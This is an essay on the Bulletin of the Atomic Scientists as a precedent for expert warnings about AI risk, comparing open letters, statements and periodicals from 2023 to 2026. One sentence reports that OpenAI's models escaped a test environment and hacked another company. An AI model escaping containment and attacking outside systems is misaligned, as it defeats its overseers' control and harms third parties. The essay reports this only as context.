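# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a Model for Expert Commentary on AI Risk

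## What the Bulletin is, and where AI researchers now publish their warnings

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit media organisation in Chicago that publishes on human-made dangers: nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence. Scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded it in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think humanity is to a self-inflicted catastrophe, represented by midnight. In January 2026 they set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before.

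Many AI researchers now issue similar warnings about their own field. Some warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They mostly sign letters and one-sentence statements, contribute to assessment reports, and post on forums and company websites, rather than start magazines. The Bulletin is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to do this better, since its founders were also technical people who felt responsible for what they had built, and their publication has lasted eighty years. But they worked under unusual conditions, and some of what worked for them may be of little use to others.

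### How it began

In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck sent the US government a warning. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, now known as the Franck Report, advised against an early, unannounced attack on Japan and predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Atomic Scientists of Chicago was founded on 26 September by scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Chicago arm of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb. Only people who had worked on some aspect of the bomb could join, and about 200 did, some 90% of the laboratory's scientists by the AIP's count. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, started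 the Bulletin with John Simpson, Hyman Goldsmith and others, and the first issue came out in December, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017).

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us* page describes its founding as an "emergency action" to draw fellow scientists into policy and help the public understand what the bombings meant. Other groups soon took on other parts of the work, as Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, explains in *Kennette Benedict's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016). The Bulletin published ideas and kept the conversation going, the Federation of American Scientists wrote policy analysis for Washington, and the Council for a Livable World, which the physicist Leo Szilard set up in 1962, lobbied senators and helped elect sympathetic ones. The Clock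 arrived in 1947, when the editors wanted a magazine cover that would attract a wider readership and had no money for a designer. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the physicists, drew it for free.

### What it is today

The Bulletin now publishes a free website and a subscription magazine that appears six times a year. By the organisation's own count in its *2025 Annual Report*, the website has more than 500,000 readers a month and the magazine is in 7,500 libraries. The Bulletin also holds public events, including roughly one webinar a month in 2025. At its annual fundraising evening that November, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, discussed AI as an existential risk.

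Paid journalists run and edit the Bulletin and do some of the reporting, while outside experts write a large share of the articles. Under *The Bulletin's publishing contract and terms* (2023), the editors may assign an article or an author may submit one, and the two sides then agree in writing on its subject, length and due date. John Mecklin, a journalist, became editor-in-chief in 2014. Sharon Weinberger has since succeeded him, according to the *What's new at the Bulletin* page. Experts write data-based pieces as well as opinion essays. For example, the Nuclear Notebook, a column that began in 1987, counts the warheads of each nuclear-armed state with almost no attempt at style.

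The Bulletin began covering AI gradually. Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, a published conversation with Benedict, recalls that the magazine covered nuclear weapons, climate and biosecurity when he joined in 2011. Biosecurity later widened into "disruptive technologies", and he took the new name as an opening to cover AI. The coverage has since ranged from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, to ordinary misuse. A prize-winning 2025 article by Ethan Beaty discussed a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which circulated during that year's hostilities with India. By the end of 2025 the Bulletin had also begun a year-long AI project with its own investigative reporting.

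Wilson and Kaiser (2015), in *American scientists as public citizens*, a history of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' first seventy years, call it a discussion forum and a sounding board for the major debates of the nuclear age. The Bulletin, however, tells readers that it is "not a debating society" and that it tries to fix problems. It claims to be nonpartisan and admits to one prejudice, against extinction. So it is a journalistic outlet with a stated purpose, and it openly holds that the dangers matter, though its authors may differ on what to do about them.

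### The three boards

Three boards stand behind the staff, and their jobs are easy to confuse.

The Governing Board looks after the organisation's finances and communications. It took its present form in 2008, when a reform split the old board of directors in two.

The other half became the Science and Security Board, a panel of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. Its members in the spring of 2024 included physicists, climate scientists, physicians, political scientists, a retired air force general and a former governor of California. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page lists the panel's duties. Its members set the Clock. They also speak for the organisation in public, in coordination with the chief executive. They serve as the editorial advisory board, advising the staff on articles and programmes. They track the threats and report on them to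 the Governing Board and the chief executive, and they look for new contributors and new members.

The Board of Sponsors has the fewest duties and the most famous members. Albert Einstein founded it in 1948, and its first chair was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. According to Sinclaire (2015), existing sponsors recruit new ones from among the world's most accomplished scientific leaders, partly to add weight to what the Bulletin publishes and partly for advice, above all on the yearly Clock statement. The sponsors then included 16 Nobel laureates. Starkey (2024) described the recruiting pool as leaders in "science and security" when announcing that Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, was joining. The sponsors' prestige no longer comes only from science, as they also include Tallinn, who made his name in software.

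Of the Bulletin's two working boards, the Governing Board is responsible for money and the Science and Security Board is responsible for the Clock. The chair of each board is automatically a member of the other, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Governance Committee* page.

### Where warnings about AI appear

The Bulletin faces at least six kinds of competition on AI. Mecklin says that it has no competitors because nobody else covers man-made existential risks as a whole, and he may well be right about that full range.

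An open letter is a public text in which many signatories ask named actors to do something. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An expert statement is shorter, and its signatories declare a shared judgement but may not ask anyone to act. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released in May 2023. It placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

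Both of these appear once. A standing assessment is a joint expert judgement that the same body reissues at intervals. The Doomsday Clock is one example. The main one for AI is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Specialist publications are magazines, newsletters or sites with an editor that publish regularly on AI and its risks. AI Frontiers, which carries essays by outside experts with support from the Center for AI Safety, is probably the closest in form to the Bulletin.

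Two other kinds of publication have no independent editor. On research forums, such as the Alignment Forum, researchers post their own work on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and other researchers criticise it in the comments. Company essays come from the firms whose products they warn about. For example, Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), published *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023 to explain why it builds systems that it thinks could become very dangerous.

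| Venue | Who writes | Who decides what appears | How often | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bulletin | Outside experts and staff journalists | The editors; for the Clock, the Science and Security Board | Website continuously, magazine six times a year, Clock each January | The public, policymakers and scientists |
| Open letter | A few drafters; many others sign | The drafters and the host organisation | Once | Named companies or governments, and the press |
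| Expert statement | A few drafters; experts sign | The drafters and the host organisation | Once | The public and policymakers |
| Standing assessment (International AI Safety Report) | A large panel of researchers | The chair and the writers, after comments from governments' nominees | About once a year | Policymakers |
| Specialist publication | Staff, outside contributors or both | An editor | Regularly, often weekly or more | Interested readers and people who work on policy |
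| Research forum | Researchers | Each author, within the moderators' rules | Continuously | Other researchers |
| Company essay | Executives or staff | The company | Irregularly | The public, governments, customers and rivals |

The Bulletin's row is the longest because the Bulletin does several jobs. Its editors select and correct outsiders' writing, its experts issue a joint judgement every January, and readers find both under the same name. In AI, separate organisations do these jobs, and a reader who sees the one-sentence statement in a newspaper won't necessarily come across the International AI Safety Report. This isn't necessarily a failing, since the atomic scientists also divided their work among the Bulletin, the Federation and the Council. But they kept one place that the general public could return to, and it isn't clear that AI has one.

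### A test for what carries over

Copying the look of the Bulletin is easy; anyone can draw a clock. Benedict, in her conversation with Mecklin, points out that the Clock takes its authority from the scientific and research community, and a drawing does not supply that. For any feature of the Bulletin, then, there are three things to ask:

1. What did the feature do for the Bulletin?
2. What condition did it depend on?
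3. Does that condition hold for AI?

A feature of the Bulletin carries over to AI when the conditions that made it work also hold for AI. The answer to the third question will often be "partly", and then it matters which part carries over.

Benedict, who teaches at a university, told Mecklin that her students know strikingly little about nuclear weapons. She attributed this partly to secrecy, since nuclear weapons are a state secret and AI and climate change are not. She was arguing for a place in the school curriculum, not comparing ways to publish, but the contrast is relevant to the early Bulletin, where people who had worked on the bomb explained it to people who had not.

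That gave the Bulletin's readers an account of the weapon from people with first-hand knowledge, when very few such people existed and the army controlled what they could say. The founders also had a political reason to want this. According to the Bulletin's short account of its origins, they feared that leaders acting behind military secrecy might take their countries into nuclear confrontations without the full consent of their citizens.

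The feature depended on a state-enforced gap in knowledge between insiders and the public. After Japan had stopped fighting, the Manhattan District, the army office in charge of the bomb project, wrote to Szilard that the limits on releasing information still applied. Scientists could discuss the consequences of the bomb, but they could not freely publish what they knew, and not all of them wanted to. Citing the physicist James Cronin, Benedict told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Bulletin's board passed up a chance to publish the design of an atomic bomb in the early 1970s. Some of the scientists thought it was a mistake when another magazine, *The Progressive*, later published such a design.

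The condition holds only in part for AI. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, researchers publish thousands of papers on how they work, and some companies let anyone download their models. Outsiders can now test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour, while nobody outside a government could do anything comparable with a warhead in 1945. A publication on AI risk therefore adds less by describing the technology than the Bulletin did.

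AI companies still keep a good deal secret. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method, computing power and data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders also depend on the companies for most of what they learn about unreleased models, internal safety tests, and accidents during development. Some military uses of AI are state secrets. But a company's secrets rest mainly on trade-secret law and employee contracts, and the company can disclose them whenever it chooses, whereas a scientist who reveals a classified weapon design may go to prison.

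The early Bulletin's feature carries over to AI in a narrower form. The public can find out roughly what AI is and what current products do, but has much more trouble learning what the companies have seen in their own tests and what they expect from the next model. An AI publication that wants to report this needs sources inside the companies and reporters who can check their claims. An eminent professor without access could do little to replace them. The publication would also face the old question, raised by the bomb's design, of how much to publish, because a full account of how a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack might help attackers.

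Benedict's explanation has a weakness that gives us reason not to be too optimistic about AI. Her students cannot say how many nuclear weapons there are in the world, although the estimate is public. The Nuclear Notebook has tracked the arsenals since 1987, and Mecklin reports that its video versions now get 80,000 to 100,000 views each. Secrecy may explain why the subject seems remote, but not why people don't know a figure that anyone can look up. Benedict half concedes this when she adds that people don't talk about nuclear weapons. If that is the larger cause, the openness of AI research will not by itself produce an informed public.

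## Choosing between a letter, a statement and a periodical

The atomic scientists tried a petition before a magazine. In July 1945 Szilard collected about 70 signatures at the Chicago laboratory for an appeal to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless he first published the surrender terms and Japan refused them. The petition went through army channels, and Truman probably never saw it. Five months later some of the same scientists published the first issue of the Bulletin.

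A petition is quick and needs no staff, but its effect may depend on whether one person reads it in time. A periodical takes years to find its readers, but an official can't keep it from them by withholding one copy. People who want to warn the public about AI face the same choice, and nearly all of their best-known warnings so far have been letters or statements.

### Five texts and their results

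In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute demanded a six-month halt that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the early signatories. It also let anyone sign online, and the study put the total at over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. Elon Musk was the most famous signatory.

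No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in April that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Google said in May that it was already training its next large model, Gemini. Some signatories still thought the letter had worked a little. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies cover for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down but admitted that nobody could know.

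In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word sentence, which did not ask any particular person or institution to act. More than 350 people had signed it at launch, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of three leading companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center required signatories to confirm a work email address. It published only the names that met its bar for prominence, because it thought a select list would carry more authority. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* had also signed the pause letter but preferred the new text in some respects. The commenter argued that a list of public figures is faster to verify and that a simple sentence keeps the discussion on topic.

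The statement had no addressee, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a response. Politicians did repeat it, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with religious leaders and politicians of the left and the right. Anyone could sign, so a reader could realistically check only the prominent names. The heads of the leading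 AI companies did not sign, and no government has adopted the prohibition.

Two more texts followed within two weeks of each other in July 2026. The first came out of a three-day conference, held mostly on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. According to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026), the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly organised the conference with help from the Domus Communis Foundation, which a retired Vatican diplomat heads, and a dozen other institutions. One partner was Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists who work on disarmament. The declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has about a thousand words under six headings. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, a coordinated slowdown of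 frontier AI development, legal liability for developers, and the elimination of all nuclear weapons. It also says no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement in AI systems without the means to monitor and halt them.

The participants signed the declaration in person at Rome's city hall on 16 July. It mainly addresses governments, and most of what it asks of them would take years. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports that David Gross, a physics laureate who spoke at the ceremony, said its suggestions were simple and that people had heard them before. Writing in Arms Control Today, Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who wrote within two weeks of the signing that the declaration's practical value would depend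 on governments turning its principles into rules.

The second text was Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Metz and Ghaffary (2026) note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been passing the statement round before publication. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until people no longer understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory signed it.

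The request went to Washington, but the replies reporters collected in the first days came from the signatories' employers. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. Google's reply to Metz and Ghaffary was one sentence about its commitment to safe AI.

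| Text | Length | What it asked for | Names | Did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several hundred words | A six-month halt to training the largest models | Over 50,000 | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Nothing specific | Over 350 at launch | All three |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | A conditional ban | Over 50,000 | No |
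| Rome declaration, July 2026 | About 1,000 words | A treaty, a slowdown, nuclear disarmament and more | About 200 in most press reports | Experts from all three companies attended |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | About 160 words | US support for tools to slow AI research | Over 1,100 on the first day | Anthropic's did |

The totals are not comparable, because two of the texts were open to the whole public and the others only to a chosen group. The last column is more informative. A short text doesn't necessarily attract the most important signatories. None of the three company heads signed the 30-word text, which called for a ban, but Pacing the Frontier is five times as long and one of them signed it. Organisers lose signatories mainly because of what a text demands, especially when it demands something of the people whose signatures they want.

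### What people meant when they signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter whether signing it meant they agreed with its text. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, since they expected messages from their own MIT addresses to reach that group. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 signatories in person, and others filled in online forms.

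Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

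They signed anyway, for different purposes. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down, since no company could leave the race on its own. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference, unlike a thousand signatures. Many wanted to get the public's attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy with that side effect even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, a software researcher, was mainly worried about extinction and thought that convincing even one person to take AI risks more seriously would be worth a lot.

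These signatories' worries differed as much as their purposes. Few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. They talked more about false information, lost jobs, badly paid data workers, fraud, and the concentration of power in a few companies. All agreed that AI development was going too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, described signing as weighing up a text and finding that one agrees with it on average.

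The study was a course paper without peer review, about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and MIT was overrepresented. The interviewees also approved how the paper portrayed them, which may have softened some opinions. So we can't use it to estimate what share of the 50,000 disagreed with the letter. But even a small sample is enough to establish, as this one does, that some well-informed people signed a text they largely rejected.

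Both critics and supporters can misread a list of signatories. The week the letter was published, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that it was about science-fiction dangers and ignored the real ones. That was a fair objection to much of the text, but many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about the same real harms as the critics. Supporters are also mistaken when they assume that every signatory wanted a pause.

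Pacing the Frontier dealt with this better. Its website printed personal comments next to the list, 76 of them by the day after launch, so readers could see some of the disagreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote there that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Other signatories explained themselves on social media. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI employee did not favour stopping at all. The organisers found one sentence that all three could sign, and adding the comments took them very little effort.

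### What a broad text leaves out

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised and analysed the drafting in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published in his AI newsletter the day after the launch. The signatories ask for preparations without saying whether anyone should slow down now. The text uses "pacing" where earlier texts used "pause", and it does not specify how bad the dangers might be. People can therefore sign without believing that the evidence already justifies a slowdown, and without taking a position on extinction.

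Mowshowitz also printed a hostile clause-by-clause reading by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. Soares welcomed the statement's admission that society may need to buy time. But he objected that a casual reader will take "address emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while a signatory may be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He also complained that the statement presents security measures and oversight as if they would help against a self-improving superintelligence, with no argument that they would.

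Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it won the support of people who would otherwise have stayed away. He is probably right if the aim is to show politicians that concern is widespread inside the companies. Soares's complaint is stronger when someone tries to act on the text. An official who wants to help has to decide which risks the tools are for and how much slowing they should allow, and the statement specifies neither. Clarke, who follows these matters for a living, called its request vague.

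News reports also lose some of the careful wording. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in Fortune that the signatories wanted help building tools to slow AI if this ever became necessary. Gold's CNN article opened by saying that they had urged the government to slow development, which is a different request, although it later quoted the actual one. The distinction had been essential to getting people like Ball to sign.

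A periodical has room for detail that a broad statement must leave out. Mowshowitz's article contains the full statement, explanations from eight signatories, and Soares's objections with Mowshowitz's replies. An editor can also correct a mistake the next morning, while the organiser of a letter may need thousands of signatories to agree to the new wording. A periodical can also return to a subject when the facts change, as the Nuclear Notebook does with warheads.

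An article in a periodical is usually not news in itself. A single page signed by more than a thousand employees of rival companies is, and a reporter can explain it in two sentences. A careful article about the same danger competes with everything else published that day. The Bulletin makes news once a year with the Doomsday Clock, but most of its articles reach people who already read it or were searching for the subject.

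The two forms can also work together. In July 2025 the Bulletin printed the full text of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), an earlier declaration on preventing nuclear war, with an editor's note saying that about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts had met in Chicago to draft recommendations. A year later it hosted the text of the Rome declaration on its website, where readers could find it after the ceremony. The morning after the event, it also published a report, Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, which Mecklin co-wrote.

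This arrangement poses a risk to the periodical. Daniel Holz, who chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, spoke at the press conference that launched the Rome declaration. Readers may reasonably wonder whether the magazine would print a severe critique of a text he helped to present. The magazine can resolve that doubt only by printing such a critique when it receives a good one.

### The charge of lobbying

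Critics often say that people sign these texts out of self-interest. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction to bring in heavy regulation that would crush their smaller competitors. Musk's signature on the pause letter fits this complaint, because he incorporated his own AI company, X.AI, in the same month, and the pause would have held OpenAI back for half a year.

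Companies do use letters as a business tool. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes an open letter of July 2026 in favour of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, which warned of misuse and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). Pacing the Frontier appeared later that month, and by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic's staff supplied a little under half of the signatures around the launch. A cynic could read all three texts as part of one commercial dispute.

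The replies to the charge of self-interest do not work equally well for every text. Many signatories had nothing to sell. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees included retired academics and law professors, though also some chief executives. The 22-word statement asked for no particular rule, so it's hard to say which rule the company heads were lobbying for. But that reply is weaker than it looks, because a general alarm can build support for regulation that large companies can easily afford.

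Pacing the Frontier's signatories argue that the companies cannot slow down alone. An agreement among competitors to do so could break antitrust law, a problem that Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed. An employee who sincerely wanted a slowdown would therefore have good reason to ask the government for help. A lobbyist would too, so the request alone doesn't show whether the person making it is sincere.

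It helps to consider how a text would burden the people who sign it. The pause letter would have burdened mainly OpenAI and Google, whose leaders did not sign. Pacing the Frontier requires nothing of the companies in the short run, which makes it easy for them to endorse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the frontier AI company Thinking Machines, noticed this gap. He signed, and added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. If governments ever used the mechanisms, however, the signatories' employers would have to slow work that brings in revenue. Self-interest explains some signatures on these texts, but it is a poor explanation for most of them.

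People with a stake in an issue can still be right about it, but this defence works better for an article than for a letter. A letter has little room for evidence, so readers have to rely on who signed it, and any doubts about the signatories extend to the warning. When an article sets out its evidence, a reader who distrusts the author can still check the claims. Organisers who expect to be accused of lobbying would do well to publish a full argument alongside the list of signatories.

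### How a letter goes wrong

The first trouble with an open letter usually comes from its list of signatories. The pause letter's early list included Xi Jinping, the president of China, who had certainly not signed, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he hadn't. The institute stopped displaying new names while it checked the backlog. Its checks on the most prominent signatories were better, but a single false name can shift news coverage from the danger to the list.

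The Center for AI Safety checked signatures on the statement it published two months later, which created a different problem. Some people overlooked the confirmation email, other submissions looked fake, and new names took days to appear. One supporter complained that the delay wasted the hours when the statement was getting the most attention. He also pointed out that academics gain little from knowing that Hinton has signed. They want to see who has signed at their own university, which requires a long, up-to-date list. A list that is open to everyone, checked thoroughly and published immediately needs staff on the day, and organisers who lack them should probably restrict who can sign.

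Anonymous signatures may be the only way for some employees to take part, but outsiders have to trust the organisers that these signatories are genuine. A launch-day copy of the Pacing the Frontier list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified" signatories, but readers can't confirm the verification of those who are unnamed.

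Even the number of people who signed the Rome declaration is unclear. The printed text says that the participants adopted it but gives no names. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reported more than 200 signatories. A photograph caption in Diaz-Maurin's report for the Bulletin mentions over a dozen Nobel laureates who signed, while *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) counts more than 30 who gathered in Rome. These figures could all be correct if some laureates came and did not sign. But the declaration's authority rests on its laureates, and the organisers could have settled the matter by listing the signatories at the foot of the page.

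The second kind of failure is a demand that nobody can meet. The pause letter addressed all laboratories together, but each could only decide for itself. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies did not trust one another to stop. The Statement on Superintelligence has a similar gap. It makes lifting the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support but doesn't specify who would judge either. The Rome declaration asks for a treaty on "reckless" uses but doesn't define them.

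Organisers can often tell before publication whether their letter is a protest in the form of a request. They could ask their first twenty signatories whether they expect the addressee to comply. If almost all say no, as Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees did, the letter is a protest. Protests can be useful, but they need different wording, and their organisers shouldn't treat compliance as the aim. After publication, a warning sign is widespread praise without any commitment to act.

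Finally, nobody can answer questions about what a letter means on behalf of everyone who signed it. The Future of Life Institute did post answers to common questions and, in April 2023, a paper of policy recommendations, but the signatories had not signed those, so the institute was speaking only for itself. Two students had to send 143 emails to find out what some of the signatories thought. This becomes a problem when journalists ask individual signatories to interpret the text and get incompatible answers.

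An older declaration avoided much of this. The Rome text ends with a line from the manifesto that Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others issued in 1955, urging people to remember their humanity and forget the rest. Besides appealing to governments, that manifesto called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of the new weapons, which its signatories could help to arrange themselves. The first meeting took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the organisation that grew out of it helped to arrange the conference in Rome. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists public awareness and momentum among the aims of that conference, and a permanent body is better placed to pursue them than 200 participants are once the conference is over.

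### Which form for which purpose

A short statement without a demand is the best way to show that a belief is widespread among people who might seem to disagree. Schulman said he signed Pacing the Frontier partly because it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it. An employee who thinks colleagues don't share a concern may keep quiet, and a public list of signatories can change that in a day. The method works best the first time, because a second statement of the same belief is news only if it adds something, such as new kinds of signatories.

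An open letter suits a decision that one identifiable body can take soon. The organisers should name that body, ask for something within its power, and name a person who can answer for the text in the week after publication. Of the five AI texts, Pacing the Frontier comes closest because it has a single addressee, but it sets no date and does not specify what the tools should contain. A long declaration like Rome's is more useful as a programme for people who will go on working together. If no organisation supports it, few people will read it to the end.

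A periodical is the right choice when the public needs to understand why experts are worried, where they disagree and what has changed since last year, but a poor one for a group with a single message and no money for editors. Such a group can publish its argument in an existing publication, collect signatures for a short text citing it, and offer the replies to the same publication. The Bulletin already prints both declarations and essays by outside experts, so a group can do this without founding a magazine, at least on AI and nuclear weapons.

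## Choosing who writes: scientists, company insiders and journalists

The Bulletin's founders hardly had to think about which experts to ask, because the people who knew most about the bomb were the ones starting the magazine, and most of them were returning to universities. The people who know most about the newest AI systems usually work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. An editor can ask these insiders to write, or ask someone who knows less but has less at stake.

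### What the founders had

The Chicago scientists made a fairly narrow claim. As Benedict paraphrased the Franck Report for the Nuclear Museum, its signatories thought they probably knew more than anyone about what the weapon would do, and felt a duty as citizens to describe the danger. They did not claim to be politicians or ask to make policy.

In the autumn of 1945 Congress was considering a War Department bill that the younger scientists feared would put even university research on nuclear physics under military secrecy. They sent representatives to Washington and within a month had a small volunteer-run office there. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) describes members of Congress and journalists as eager to meet the scientists. By the end of the year the bill was in trouble, and a rival bill proposed a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress later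 created.

Some famous physicists took the other side. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the War Department's bill quickly. All three had advised the Secretary of War on the use of the bomb that summer, and working closely with officials may have made them more inclined to agree with them. Eminence alone doesn't explain the split, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scientists and public issues* (1982) names Szilard and Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, as leaders of the opposition.

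University posts gave the founders an income that did not depend on the army's approval. Rabinowitch, for example, became a professor at the University of Illinois and kept editing the Bulletin. Their independence had limits, because the government paid for much of American physics after the war. Von Hippel says their influence also faded quickly as public interest fell and they returned to research and teaching. A magazine suited such scientists because they could write for it without giving up their jobs. Scientists still seem willing to do so. Mecklin recalls that when he joined the Bulletin, he could phone or email almost any major scientist and get an answer, and that experts came to him with ideas for articles.

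The Bulletin also published insiders who had not left their roles, such as Oppenheimer (1953), who wrote *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* while advising the government. His advisory career ended the following year, after he had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, which shows what an insider could lose by disagreeing.

### Bethe and Garwin

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war and later won a Nobel Prize for explaining how the sun produces energy. Richard Garwin worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos in his early twenties and spent most of his career at IBM while advising the government on defence. In March 1968 they published an article in *Scientific American* on missile defence, which then meant shooting down incoming missiles with nuclear-armed interceptors. They explained how an attacker could use decoys and other tricks to confuse or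 blind the radars that guided the interceptors.

The article was well timed, because the government planned to put the interceptors in the suburbs of large cities and residents were furious. Von Hippel credits Bethe and Garwin with making the technical argument accessible to members of Congress who had become interested because of the protests. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then invited scientific critics to testify. The Senate approved funding for the first two sites only when the vice president broke a tie. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

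The two men became models of the responsible insider. In March 1969, Bethe spoke at a meeting of scientists at MIT about the misuse of science. Rabinowitch covered the meeting in an article that the Bulletin later republished as *A view from the height of the Vietnam War* (2023). When Bethe died, Garwin and von Hippel praised him in *In Memoriam* (2005) as a citizen-advocate who tried to stem the arms race.

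Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian of science who co-wrote the Bulletin's seventieth-anniversary history, challenged this reputation in the magazine in January 2026. According to a summary in its newsletter, reposted by the British peace group Salisbury CND as *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026), he argued that Bethe and Garwin opposed the Pentagon's missile defences in public but kept working privately on behalf of the same policy. By Wilson's account, Bethe was a highly paid consultant to contractors developing the system.

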